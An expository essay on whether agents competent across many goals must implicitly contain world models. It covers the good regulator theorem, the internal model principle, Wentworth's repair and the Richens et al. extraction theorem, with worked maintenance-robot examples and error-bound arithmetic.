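# Whether Agents Competent Across Many Goals Must Implicitly Encode World Models

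## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A world model is a means of predicting what will happen if an agent takes a particular action in a particular situation. Engineers build some agents around such a predictor. Other agents have no predictor in their design and learn by trial and error which actions work, yet many of them can handle a wide range of tasks. Researchers in control theory, cognitive science and artificial intelligence have long disagreed over whether such broad competence requires a world model, that is, whether an agent that can reach almost any goal it is given must know how its world works.

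An agent here is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and selects actions, such as a robot, a game-playing program or an animal. "Know" is harder to define, and much of the disagreement is about what it means. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) stated the question mathematically, and the later theorems keep most of its vocabulary.

### A robot, a broken machine and an engineer

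Richens and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a maintenance robot that can either try to repair a faulty machine itself or find an engineer and report the fault. They give no numbers for this example, so the ones below are arbitrary and only illustrate the arithmetic.

A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, for instance "robot beside the machine, panel shut". An action is something the robot can do in a state. The transition function, written P(s'|s,a), gives the probability that the environment moves to state s' when the agent takes action a in state s. Part of the robot's transition function might look like this:

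| State s | Action a | Next state s' | P(s'\|s,a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the machine, panel shut | Open the panel | Panel open | 0.9 |
| Beside the machine, panel shut | Open the panel | Panel jammed | 0.1 |
| Panel open | Replace the fuse | Machine running | 0.8 |
| Panel open | Replace the fuse | Machine still dead | 0.2 |
| At the engineer's door | Knock | Engineer told | 0.6 |
| At the engineer's door | Knock | No answer | 0.4 |

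A controlled Markov process consists of states, actions and a transition function, with no reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Richens and colleagues also assume that there are finitely many states and at least two actions, that the probabilities stay fixed over time, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The last condition rules out irreversible changes, including disasters. In the robot's world, it means that a jammed panel can come loose and a repaired machine can break again.

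A policy is the rule that maps what an agent has seen to what it does next. A goal-conditioned policy also takes a goal as input, so the same robot can be told to "mend the machine" today and "go and charge" tomorrow. The policy may use the whole history, and often it must, because a robot halfway through a list of errands has to keep track of which ones it has done.

Richens and colleagues build goals from sub-goals. Each sub-goal specifies desired states or actions and whether they should occur now, at the next step, or eventually. Sub-goals join into sequences, which the agent must complete in order, and sequences join into either-or goals, which the agent meets by completing any one of them. The robot's task could then be a choice between two sequences. In the first, it opens the panel now, finds it open at the next step and replaces the fuse, and finds the machine running at the step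 after that. In the second, it leaves the workshop now, eventually reaches the engineer's door and knocks, and has told the engineer at the step after that. Since the two sequences begin with different actions, the robot's first move commits it to one of them. Goal depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence, which here is three.

The word "eventually" sets no time limit. In a world where every state is reachable from every other, a persistent enough robot reaches the engineer's door with probability 1, so that route can fail only at the knock, which succeeds with probability 0.6. The repair route can fail at the panel or the fuse, and it succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The best possible policy therefore opens the panel.

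The failure rate, δ, measures how far an agent may fall short of that best policy. An agent has failure rate δ up to depth n if, for every goal of depth n or less,

P(agent meets the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent meets the goal).

The name can mislead, because a robot with δ = 0 still fails to get the machine mended 28 times in 100, though no agent could fail less often. With δ = 0.1 the robot must succeed with probability at least 0.648, and only the repair route meets that threshold. With δ = 0.2 the threshold drops to 0.576 and either route meets it, so the robot's choice reveals less about the odds. At δ = 1 the threshold is 0, so the inequality guarantees nothing.

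"Almost any goal" means every goal up to some depth, each met nearly as often as possible. This is a heavy demand because the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth (Cifuentes 2026, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*), although the proofs need far fewer of them.

Some goals require hardly any knowledge of how likely each move is to succeed. Cifuentes gives the example of five positions in a row, where moves left and right each have their own probability of success, and a successful move off either end leads back to the centre. If the goal is to reach the centre eventually, quite different policies succeed with certainty whatever those probabilities are. If the goal is to reach an end and be back in the centre at the next step, the agent has only one attempt to return, and the better policy depends on which move is more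 reliable. An agent that does well on goals of this second kind, whatever the probabilities, has in some way taken account of them.

### Two uses of "world model"

Richens and colleagues define a world model as any approximation P̂(s'|s,a) of the transition function that satisfies |P̂(s'|s,a) − P(s'|s,a)| ≤ ε for some error bound ε. A bound of 1 is trivial, since any guess at a probability meets it. One-step predictions are enough because the agent can chain them to forecast longer courses of action, but their errors compound. Suppose the robot underestimates the probability of success at each of the two repair steps by 0.05. It then estimates the repair's chance of success at 0.85 × 0.75, about 0.64, and still rightly prefers it to the engineer. If it underestimates each step by 0.1, the estimate falls to 0.56 and the robot goes for the engineer, which makes its chance of success a sixth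 lower than if it had chosen the repair.

Many researchers use "world model" to mean a representation of the current state. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) use the term this way in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose control network represents the robot's position on a simplified floor plan of the room, and they deliberately leave the effects of actions to future work. A maintenance robot could have a flawless model of this kind, correctly representing its own location and the condition of an electrical panel, without any information about how often replacing a fuse fixes the fault.

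The difference matters when one weighs evidence. Li and colleagues cite an earlier study of a network trained on the game Othello, in which simple functions of the network's internal activity recover the state of the board. That finding bears on state representation. The theorem of Richens and colleagues assumes that the agent sees the state outright, so representing it is no achievement, and what remains to be learned is the transitions. (When the agent's signals do not fully reveal the state, a condition known as partial observability, the two kinds of knowledge become hard to separate.)

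Other work uses "world model" even more loosely. The survey *World Models* (2026) organises the field under implicit representations and future predictions. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds the phrase applied to video generators, learned simulators and systems that predict observations and actions together, and adopts a broad definition that covers structure, state and dynamics. From here on, "world model" means a predictor that approximates the transition function, and a representation of the state alone is called a "state representation".

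### Model-based and model-free training

In reinforcement learning, an agent improves by acting and receiving reward. Model-based methods give the agent an explicit predictor of its environment, or have it learn one, and then use the predictor to choose actions or generate simulated practice. In *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), a large network first learned a compressed model of the environment, and a small controller then learned the task using features from that model. Model-free methods have no such predictor. They adjust the policy directly from experience, or they learn a value function, which estimates how much future reward to expect from a given situation. These labels describe how people build and train an agent, so they do not settle what the finished agent contains. Whether an agent encodes a world model is therefore a question mainly about model-free agents, which might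 learn the dynamics of their environment although nobody designed them to.

The word "planning" also needs care. Lecture slides from McGill University's *Model-Based RL* (2026), which follow the standard textbook by Sutton and Barto, use it for any improvement of a policy or value function using a model. That includes practice in a simulator long before the agent acts, after which the agent might choose its actions without consulting the model. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses the word only for what happens while the agent is deciding how to act, as does the fourth claim below.

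### Four claims

People who agree that an agent "has" a world model may mean any of four things.

1. The agent's choices determine a model. Someone puts many goals to the robot, notes its choices, and computes an approximate transition function from the record, without looking inside the robot. This is extraction. Each choice contributes a little: if a robot with δ = 0.1 sets off for the engineer, the engineer route must offer at least nine tenths of the repair route's chance of success.

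2. Something inside the agent carries that model. In a neural network this would be a pattern of activity from which a simple function can read the model off. Li and colleagues, writing about state representations, insist on "simple" because an elaborate enough reading function could do the modelling itself. They also deny that accurate output is sufficient. A program could predict every next position in tic-tac-toe from a stored table of move sequences, and they see little point in saying that such a program has a model of the game.

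3. The agent's choices depend on it. A network may hold a perfectly legible model in a part that the later computation never reads. The usual test is to alter the internal pattern and see whether behaviour changes to match. If an experimenter could lower the robot's internal estimate for the fuse from 0.8 to 0.3, a robot that relied on the estimate would start fetching the engineer.

4. The agent plans by simulating with it. Bush and colleagues ask for three things: the agent forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. The robot would run through both routes before moving and compare the results. Another robot, which had found over thousands of attempts that opening the panel tends to work out, could make the same first move without any such comparison.

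The fourth claim implies the second and third, since an agent that simulates with a model must carry that model and act on it. The theorems most directly address the first claim, which concerns behaviour seen from outside. Richens and colleagues say their proof establishes that the policy encodes a world model, but leaves open whether the agent uses it for planning or anything else. The second claim does not guarantee the first, because an agent that predicts accurately but plans badly will make poor choices, and a model computed from those choices may understate what the agent has learned. Argument and experiment are needed to determine whether the first claim can support the others.

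### The main positions

Richens and colleagues argue that any agent with a bounded failure rate over a sufficiently varied set of simple multi-step goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment, and that this model can be computed from the agent's policy. They make an exception for agents that pursue only next-step goals. Cifuentes extends the result to agents that randomise and to partially observable environments.

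Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, maintain that no real agent is competent across all goals. They argue that an agent needs an accurate model only of the transitions its successes depend on, and may be quite wrong about the rest. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) makes the related claim that good average performance over a fixed set of tasks implies a partial world model.

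The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued the opposite in "Intelligence without representation" (1991). He held that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can arise from continual sensing and acting without explicit representations.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, treat having a model as partly a matter of the observer's interpretation. They show that whenever an agent keeps things within desired bounds, an observer can interpret it as holding beliefs about its environment and updating them, though the beliefs may be trivial. Their title refers to Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's 1970 claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system.

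## The older claim that every good regulator is a model

When Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970), engineers generally regarded a model as an optional aid to designing a controller. Conant and Ashby set out to show that a model is necessary. They inferred from this that a brain, insofar as it is successful and efficient at keeping its owner alive, must learn by forming models of its environment. Thobani documents in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* that psychologists, neuroscientists and roboticists have cited the result as proof that good control requires an internal model. The mathematics supports a far weaker conclusion. Attempts to prove the stronger claim led to an idea that reappears in the recent theorems, that an agent needs a model when it does not know in advance which goal it will have to pursue.

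### What Conant and Ashby proved

A regulator acts to keep outcomes steady despite disturbances. Conant and Ashby's example is a hunter firing at a pheasant, with the wind and the bird's angle of approach as disturbances. The movements of the bird and the gun make up the system, S, and events in the hunter's brain make up the regulator, R. Together S and R determine the outcome, Z, which is a hit or a miss. The probabilities P(R|S) describe the regulator's behavior by giving the chance of each response in each state of the system.

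One natural standard of success is that Z always falls among the good outcomes. Conant and Ashby discuss this standard but build their proof on another. They call a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as small as possible, where

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z).

Entropy measures how unpredictable the outcome is. It is zero if the same outcome always occurs.

The proof first shows that under an optimal regulator, each state of the system leads to only one outcome. Suppose a system has three equally likely states, and the regulator's responses to the second and third always produce outcome A. In the first state, it chooses with equal probability between a response that produces A and one that produces B. A then occurs with probability 5/6 and B with probability 1/6, so the entropy is about 0.65 bits. If the regulator always chose the response that produces A, the entropy would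 be zero. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) gives these figures and the general reason, which is that moving probability from a less likely outcome to a more likely one always lowers entropy. A regulator that mixes outcomes within a state can therefore be improved.

Some randomness may remain, because two responses can lead to the same outcome in a given state. Conant and Ashby regard this randomness as needless complexity and remove it by choosing one response for each state. This leaves a function h from states to responses. They call such a regulator a model because its actions are "the system's actions as seen through a mapping h".

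### A perfect regulator that models nothing

In reinforcement learning terms, h is a deterministic policy. It gives only the action taken in each state, whereas a world model also predicts the results of actions the agent never takes. The policy may even give the same action in every state.

Thobani illustrates this with a golfer. The state of the system is the location of the hole, and the regulator's response is the angle of the putter, from 60 to 120 degrees. The ground slopes so that the ball always ends up in the hole. A putter fixed at 63 degrees therefore achieves zero entropy in the outcome, and its constant angle counts as a function of the hole's location. By Conant and Ashby's definition the putter models the location, though its angle carries no information about where the hole is.

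Any stroke works on this golf course, but the same thing can happen when the choice of stroke matters. Suppose a stroke at 90 degrees sinks the ball wherever the hole is, while every other angle works for only some locations. The golfer now has to discover the right stroke, perhaps through long practice, but still never needs to know where the hole is.

The "every" in Conant and Ashby's title does not hold either. They acknowledge that other regulators can be equally successful without being functions of the state, but dismiss them as unnecessarily complex. Thobani doubts that judgement, because a noiseless regulator may be harder to build than a slightly noisy one. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that Conant and Ashby first describe a regulator that receives information about disturbances, but their proof has it observe the system's state directly. A device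 that only copied its input to its output could therefore count as a model of a very complicated system.

Minimal entropy is also a strange measure of success. By this standard, a thermostat that reliably held a room at 350°F would be excellent. One commenter on Wentworth's post imagined a city whose streets fill with rubbish unless someone intervenes, and intervention only sometimes works. A regulator that does nothing makes the outcome certain, so it counts as optimal. Another commenter replied that "good" here means only good at keeping things regular, which is a fair reading of the theorem. But the corollary about brains needs more than regularity, because it concerns survival, and death is also a highly predictable outcome.

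It is unclear whether the theorem covers ordinary thermostats. The explanatory essay uses one as its main example, with S as the outside temperature. A commenter objected that a real thermostat measures the room temperature, which is the outcome, and not the weather. The essay's author proposed linking many copies of the diagram, one for each moment, but the commenter answered that each response would still depend on the previous outcome and not on S. The objection seems right, because an assumption of the proof fails whether S is the weather or the latest reading. The thermostat does not observe the weather, and the latest reading and R do not fix the next temperature, because the weather affects it as well.

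### The internal model principle

Control theorists developed a more rigorous result for feedback, the internal model principle, which Virgo and colleagues trace to a 1976 paper by Francis and Wonham. Wonham (2018) states it in two parts. A controller that uses error feedback and regulates perfectly must contain an internal model. If a controller's perfect regulation survives small changes in the system's parameters, it must both use error feedback and contain an internal model.

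The classical version concerns a controller that must keep some quantity equal to a reference signal while a disturbance pushes it away. Both signals come from outside and follow fixed laws. For example, a room loses heat at a constant rate, and a heater's output is proportional to the gap between the target temperature and the actual one. If the gap closed, the heater would shut off and the room would cool, so the gap never closes for good. Perfect regulation needs a component that accumulates past error and keeps the heater running at a steady level once the error is zero. This component produces a constant signal to match the constant heat loss, and in that sense it models the loss. If the disturbance oscillates, the controller needs a component that can oscillate at the same frequency.

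Wonham also developed an abstract version that does not depend on linear equations. According to the explanatory essay *The Internal Model Principle*, its conclusion is that the controller's states correspond one to one with the states the whole system settles into, and evolve in step with them. The assumptions are strong. While regulation succeeds, the controller's next state must depend only on its present one, and its sequence of states must be enough, in principle, to identify where the whole system started. Thobani argues that the definition of a model is still too loose. His counterexample is a bicycle's suspension spring, whose length tracks the height of the ground under the front wheel. The spring meets the formal criteria, but nobody could run it ahead of time to predict upcoming bumps.

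The principle also concerns a different kind of model from a world model. In the classical problem, the controller cannot influence the reference or the disturbance, so its internal model predicts how an outside signal will change, not the effects of the controller's own actions. The abstract version does not predict the effects of individual actions either, because it describes the system and controller together with a single rule of evolution that already includes the controller's behaviour.

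### Wentworth's repair

Wentworth asks when a regulator must construct a model internally, rather than just behave as if it did. He replaces minimal entropy with maximal expected utility and gives the regulator observations, X, that may only partly reveal the system's state. The best action then depends on X only through the posterior, the probability that the regulator should assign to each state after seeing X. The simplest optimal regulator therefore behaves as if it computed the posterior and discarded the rest of X. This doesn't show that it computes the posterior internally, because a table listing the right action for each observation would behave identically.

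He solves this by splitting the information into two rounds. The regulator first sees X and stores a summary, M. It then receives Y, which determines which "game" it is playing, meaning how good each action is in each state. It must act on M and Y alone.

The maintenance robot illustrates this, again with invented numbers. It inspects a machine and gets one of four readings, each implying a different probability that the fuse has blown. Hours later, a manager tells it how much calling the engineer would be worth that day. Replacing the fuse is worth 1 if it has blown and 0 otherwise, so the robot should replace it whenever the probability that it has blown exceeds the value of calling the engineer.

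| Probability that the fuse has blown | Engineer worth 0.3 | Engineer worth 0.6 | Engineer worth 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Engineer | Engineer | Engineer |
| 0.5 | Fuse | Engineer | Engineer |
| 0.7 | Fuse | Fuse | Engineer |
| 0.9 | Fuse | Fuse | Fuse |

If the engineer were always worth 0.6, the robot could store one bit from its inspection, "fuse" or "engineer", and forget the probability. If the engineer could be worth any of the three values, the four rows all differ, and the robot has to remember which row it is in.

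Wentworth's proof generalises this in four steps.

1. Two observations that give the same posterior pose the same decision problem in every game. They therefore have the same optimal strategy, where a strategy specifies an action for each possible game. (Wentworth assumes for simplicity that there is only one best strategy.)
2. The games are varied enough that, for any two different posteriors, at least one game has different best actions. Different posteriors therefore require different strategies.
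3. The regulator's strategy depends on X only through M, so different strategies require different summaries. Two observations with different posteriors can never share a summary.
4. The regulator stores as little information as possible, so two observations with the same posterior do share a summary.

M then corresponds one to one with the posterior over the system's state, which is what Wentworth means by calling it a model.

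The fourth step is needed because a robot could pass the first three by storing its raw readings in full. The posterior follows from the readings, so the robot would not have to model anything. The need to compress, which Wentworth calls an information bottleneck, forces the robot to keep only what the readings imply about the machine. An agent with plenty of memory doesn't have to compress. The theorem also requires optimal decisions, so it gives no guarantee about an agent whose decisions are good but not optimal.

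### Objections to the repair

One commenter argued that M alone does not store the posterior, because different systems can have the same optimal M. In the robot's case, M could be a label from 1 to 4, and the labels would mean nothing without the rule that turns them into actions. The commenter concluded that the posterior can be recovered from M and the optimal strategies together, so the model is in the regulator as a whole. This seems correct, but it weakens Wentworth's claim only slightly, since the regulator needs both parts to act.

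Other comments concerned neural networks. One reader summarised the post with the example of an image classifier, whose training extracts information from a dataset, X, and stores it in the network's weights, M, for use on new images. Another concluded that networks trained on very complex, open-ended tasks will build and use internal models of their environments, but conceded that real training may not be varied enough to separate every pair of posteriors. In that case, the network would store only what had affected its performance so far. Wentworth called the second reader's points basically correct, but warned that matching each architecture's parts to the theorem's variables would take careful work.

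A longer reply, *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For*, treats the result as an easy corollary of the known theorem that a probability distribution is the smallest summary that preserves everything the data reveal about an outcome. It also argues that an agent with one fixed utility function needs to model only the utility its behaviour will bring, which a good value function does without any model of the environment. On this view, the success of model-free reinforcement learning does not conflict with the regulator theorems.

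Wentworth's posterior is over the state of the system, so in the terms used here M is a state representation. M would represent the transition function only if the unknown S included the transition probabilities.

### From one goal to many

Before publishing his argument, Wentworth sketched it in a forum discussion, where another participant reported a result closer to the transition function. The participant said, without giving a proof, that one can compute all optimal value functions of an environment if and only if one knows its dynamics up to isomorphism (a renaming of states and actions). Each way of assigning rewards has its own optimal value function, which is the value function of the best policy for those rewards.

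The reason is fairly easy to see when rewards attach to states. An optimal value function V satisfies

V(s) = r(s) + γ maxₐ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s'),

where r(s) is the reward in state s, the sum runs over next states s', and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts future reward. For any list of values there is a reward that makes it optimal. Someone who can compute V for every reward can therefore search for the reward that makes V equal 1 at the engineer's door and 0 everywhere else. In any other state s, the equation then reduces to r(s) = −γ maxₐ P(door|s,a), which reveals the best available chance of reaching the door in one step. Other choices of V reveal other facts about the transition probabilities.

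The claim needs a qualification, because optimal value functions don't reveal actions that no goal requires. If one action's transition probabilities are a weighted average of two other actions' probabilities, for example, that action is never strictly the best, and deleting it would not change any optimal value function.

In both arguments, each added goal rules out some way of succeeding with less knowledge. A robot with one job can rely on a fixed action, a threshold or a value function. With the three values in the table, the robot's choices show only whether its probability for the fuse is below 0.3, between 0.3 and 0.6, between 0.6 and 0.8, or above 0.8. More closely spaced values would narrow down the probability to any desired precision. Richens and colleagues apply the same principle to transition probabilities, with goals that an outsider chooses and an agent that may be suboptimal.

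## The argument that broadly competent agents must encode a world model

Wentworth's regulator had to store a whole posterior because the game it would play was not known in advance. Richens and colleagues make a similar argument about an agent whose goals are not known in advance, with transition probabilities in place of the posterior. They assume that the agent does nearly as well as possible on every goal up to some depth, and prove that someone who knows only its choices can calculate P(s'|s,a) for every state, action and next state, to within a stated margin.

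The conference version of the paper is titled *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), while another version has "contain" in place of "need". The proof supports "need" more directly, because it shows that if two worlds have sufficiently different probabilities, no single set of choices is good enough in both.

### What the theorem assumes and concludes

As before, the environment is a finite controlled Markov process with fixed transition probabilities. It is communicating, meaning that every state is reachable from every other. The agent observes the full state. The theorem also assumes that the agent's policy is deterministic, so the same goal and history always produce the same action.

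Richens and colleagues write goals in linear temporal logic, a notation engineers use to specify how a system should behave over time. One rule of this notation is important to the proof. If a sequence contains "eventually reach s" followed by "at the next step, be in s'", only the agent's first arrival in s counts. If the agent then misses s', it fails the whole sequence and cannot try again. Without this rule, a persistent agent would eventually succeed whatever the odds, and we could infer nothing about the odds from its choices.

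The theorem concerns an agent whose failure rate is at most δ on every composite goal of depth up to n, where n is greater than 1. The agent's policy then fully determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The margin shrinks as the agent gets closer to optimal (δ falls) or can handle longer goals (n rises). At n = 1 the formula is useless, and Richens and colleagues prove separately that agents pursuing only next-step goals need no world model. The formula gives a number at n = 2, but the proof requires goals with at least three sub-goals, so the formula strictly applies only from n = 3.

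### A wager on ten radio calls

Suppose the maintenance robot can also radio the engineer's office, and someone answers with probability 0.3. In the notation, s is "at the radio", a is "call", s' is "call answered" and P = 0.3. An outsider who does not know this number can find it by giving the robot a goal that it can meet in either of two ways:

- "At most r": turn left now, then make ten calls, of which at most r get an answer.
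- "More than r": turn right now, then make ten calls, of which more than r get an answer.

Turning left or right doesn't affect whether the calls are answered, but it determines how the robot can meet the goal. After turning left, the robot succeeds only if at most r calls are answered, and after turning right, only if more than r are. Any two different actions would work in place of the turns. The outsider raises r one step at a time and notes where the robot switches from turning right to turning left.

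When r is very low, the robot should turn right, since it will very likely get more than 0 answers in ten calls. When r is high, it should turn left. At some r in between, the two bets are about equally good, and that value of r depends on P. The proof makes this precise in four steps.

1. The robot can always get back to the radio. As with the walk to the engineer's door, a persistent robot gets there with probability 1, because "eventually" sets no deadline. This step uses the finite and communicating conditions.

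2. The robot cannot improve its luck on the calls. Every trial consists of the same action in the same state, and P never changes. The robot's only freedom is in how it returns to the radio. To rule out any advantage from a clever route, Richens and colleagues add an imaginary action that carries the agent straight back from anywhere. An extra option cannot lower the best achievable chance of success. With it, the best chance of any particular pattern of i answers in m calls is Pⁱ(1 − P)ᵐ⁻ⁱ. By step 1, the real robot can match this figure without the imaginary action.

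3. Adding up the patterns gives a binomial distribution. Let X be the number of answers in m calls. The best achievable chance of completing "at most r" is P(X ≤ r), and the best chance of completing "more than r" is P(X > r).

4. Competence ties the first move to these chances. If the robot turns left, its chance of success is at most P(X ≤ r). Its failure rate requires this chance to be at least 1 − δ times the best available, so P(X ≤ r) ≥ (1 − δ) P(X > r). If it turns right, the same inequality holds with the two chances exchanged. Blunders later in the task don't loosen the constraint, because a robot that will waste some of its chances has even less room for a bad first move.

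The table shows the figures for P = 0.3 and ten calls.

| r | Chance of at most r answers | Chance of more than r answers | Smaller chance ÷ larger | Robot's bet if δ = 0 or 0.3 | Robot's bet if δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.028 | 0.972 | 0.03 | More than 0 | More than 0 |
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 | 0.18 | More than 1 | More than 1 |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | 0.62 | More than 2 | Either |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | 0.54 | At most 3 | Either |
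| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 | 0.18 | At most 4 | At most 4 |

An optimal robot turns right for r = 0, 1 and 2 and switches at r = 3. A robot with δ = 0.3 may take the worse bet only if that bet's chance of success is at least 0.7 times the better bet's. No row meets this condition, so this robot must also switch at 3, although it may fall well short of optimal in other ways. With δ = 0.5, the worse bet's chance need only be at least half the better bet's. The rows for r = 2 and r = 3 both qualify, so the switch may come at 2, 3 or 4.

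The same calculation shows why competence requires information about P. In a second workshop, identical to the first except that someone answers half the calls, the chance of at most 3 answers is 0.172, so a robot with δ = 0.3 has to turn right at r = 3. In the first workshop it has to turn left. A robot that made the same first moves in both workshops would break the condition in one of them. The argument applies whether the robot's first moves came from long training, a built-in simulator or an engineer who typed in the correct answers.

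The outsider must infer P from the switch alone. If the robot is optimal and switches at 3 in ten calls, P must lie between about 0.259 and 0.355. If the outsider knows only that δ is at most 0.5, P could be anywhere from about 0.20 to 0.42. More calls narrow the range. With a hundred calls, P = 0.3 and δ = 0.5, the switch must fall between 28 and 32, so the proportion at which the robot switches is never more than 0.02 from P. With ten calls, it could be 0.1 away.

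### From the switching point to the error bound

Let r* be the value at which the robot switches, so that it bets on "more than r* − 1" and then on "at most r*". The inequalities from step 4 rearrange to

P(X ≤ r*) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ) and P(X ≥ r*) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ).

At δ = 0, both right-hand sides are 1/2 and the two statements together define a median of X, so an optimal agent switches exactly at the median. As δ grows, the right-hand sides fall and r* can move away from the median. At δ = 0.5 both equal 1/3, so the switch in the table can fall at 2, 3 or 4.

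In the overview of the proof, Richens and colleagues mistakenly give the median as ⌊P(m + 1)⌋, meaning P(m + 1) rounded down. That is the formula for the mode, the single most likely number of successes. The two usually agree, and in the worked example both are 3. But if the office answered with probability 0.265, the formula would give 2, while the median of ten calls is 3. The error doesn't affect the full proof, which never uses the formula. The median is always mP rounded either down or up, as *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (2011) notes in a different proof. For optimal agents, this means r* is less than one whole step from mP, so the estimate r*/m is always within 1/m of P.

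For agents that are not optimal, the proof needs to limit how far r* can drift. It does this with a one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality, which limits the chance that a quantity lands far above its mean, using only its variance. The number of answers has mean mP and variance mP(1 − P), and the inequality gives

P(X ≥ r*) ≤ 1 / (1 + (r* − mP)² / (mP(1 − P)))

when r* is above the mean. The left-hand side must also be at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). Putting the two together gives (r* − mP)² ≤ mP(1 − P)/(1 − δ), and the same reasoning applies to an r* below the mean. Dividing by m,

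|r*/m − P| ≤ √( P(1 − P) / (m(1 − δ)) ).

It remains only to convert calls into depth. Each trial uses two sub-goals, one for reaching the radio and calling and one for the result, and the opening turn adds another. So m trials make a goal of depth n = 2m + 1, and substituting m = (n − 1)/2 gives the bound in the theorem. Ten calls make a goal of depth 21. (The paper uses the letter n for depth in the theorem and for trials in the proof, which is easy to trip over.)

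Richens and colleagues also derive a sharper result for agents that are nearly optimal. When δ is small and m is large, X is close to a normal distribution, and the error is at most about δ√(πP(1 − P)/(8m)) plus a constant divided by m. They express this as error scaling of O(δ/√n) + O(1/n). The 1/n term arises because r moves in whole steps, so even a perfect agent reveals P only to about one part in m. The δ/√n term is the additional error from allowing the agent to make some mistakes.

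The sharper result and the published algorithm both use a slightly different estimate, (r* − ½)/m. For the ten calls, this gives 0.25, which is outside the range of probabilities at which an optimal robot would switch at 3, whereas r*/m gives 0.3. Subtracting ½ hardly matters with thousands of trials, but with few trials the plain ratio is the better choice. It is also the one that supports the paper's remark that extraction identifies impossible and certain transitions exactly. If a transition can never happen, a competent agent bets on "at most 0" from the start, so r*/m is 0.

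### How much the bound leaves open

For an agent with δ = 0.1 on goals up to depth 100, the bound at P = 0.3 is

√( 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / (99 × 0.9) ) ≈ 0.069.

So the estimate lies between about 0.23 and 0.37. In practice the bound is quite loose. A goal of depth 100 has room for 49 complete trials, and an agent with δ = 0.1 then has to switch at 14 or 15. This gives an estimate of 0.286 or 0.306, which is at most 0.014 from the true value, or about a fifth of the error the bound allows. The bound is loose because it relies on Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with the right variance and so doesn't use the fact that the binomial has thin tails.

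The outsider cannot calculate the bound directly because it depends on the unknown P. But P(1 − P) is at most 1/4, so with these values of n and δ the error is at most about 0.075.

A high failure rate slows extraction down without preventing it. At δ = 0.9 the agent may lose nine tenths of the achievable success, and goals of depth 892 are then enough to give the same bound as depth 100 at δ = 0.1. Even a poor agent must avoid bets that are nearly hopeless, and in a long series of trials almost every bet is either nearly hopeless or nearly certain. In a thousand calls with P = 0.3, the chance of more than 350 answers is about 0.0003. A robot that turned right at r = 350 would get far less than the tenth of the best chance that δ = 0.9 still demands. This is why Richens and colleagues can say that an agent with a failure rate near 1 must still have learned an accurate model, provided it keeps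 to that rate over long enough goals. The proviso is a strong one. The rate applies to each goal separately, so the agent must never fail completely on any of the goals that the proof uses, however long they are. (In their own experiment the agents did fail completely on some goals, and extraction still worked fairly well.)

For rare transitions, the error bound can exceed the probability being estimated. At P = 0.001, with n = 100 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.0047, nearly five times the probability, so an estimate of zero would satisfy it. The goals in the proof cannot pin down the probability much better, because 49 trials of a one-in-a-thousand event will probably produce no successes. A robot that overestimated the probability tenfold would still choose "at most 0". Even an optimal robot would not switch to "more than 0" until it had 693 trials, which requires goals of depth 1,387.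 For the bound to fall to 0.001, the depth would have to exceed 2,200.

Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent with limited depth or some failure rate may not have to learn every low-probability transition. They add that this fits the intuition that such agents need only a sparse model of the more common transitions. Their conclusion doesn't quite follow from the bound, which limits what can be inferred from one family of goals. An agent competent on all goals up to depth 100 must also handle goals outside that family, and its failure rate is relative to the best achievable chance of success, however small that chance is.

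Suppose that one radio call in a thousand reaches the fire station by mistake, and that a knock on the engineer's door works with probability 0.6, as before. An outsider can give the robot a goal that it can meet either by turning left and reaching the fire station on its next call, or by turning right and having its next twenty knocks all succeed. The call has a 0.001 chance of meeting the goal and the knocks about 0.00004, and the goal has a depth of only 41. A robot that treated such mistaken calls as impossible would choose the knocks and get less than 4% of the best chance, where δ = 0.1 requires 90%. If the outsider varies the number of knocks, the robot has to choose the knocks when there are thirteen and the call when there are fourteen. Given the 0.6, the outsider can infer from these two choices that P, the probability of a mistaken call, is between about 0.0007 and 0.0015.

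So if some other transition in the environment has a middling probability, an agent needs at least a rough idea of quite rare events to be competent on every goal of moderate depth. The theorem's guarantee does not cover rare transitions, but a fully general agent is less free to ignore them than the bound suggests, and much less free than an agent that is competent only on the goals in the proof.

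### How many goals the proof needs

The proof uses only a small part of the competence that the theorem assumes. To find one transition probability, the outsider varies only r. With 49 trials, the values r = 0 to 48 give 49 useful goals, while r = 49 is uninformative because "at most 49" is certain. Richens and colleagues describe the requirement as n composite goals, which is correct for a single transition. A whole model takes such a set for each combination of state, action and next state. A world with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations, which require about 98,000 goals.

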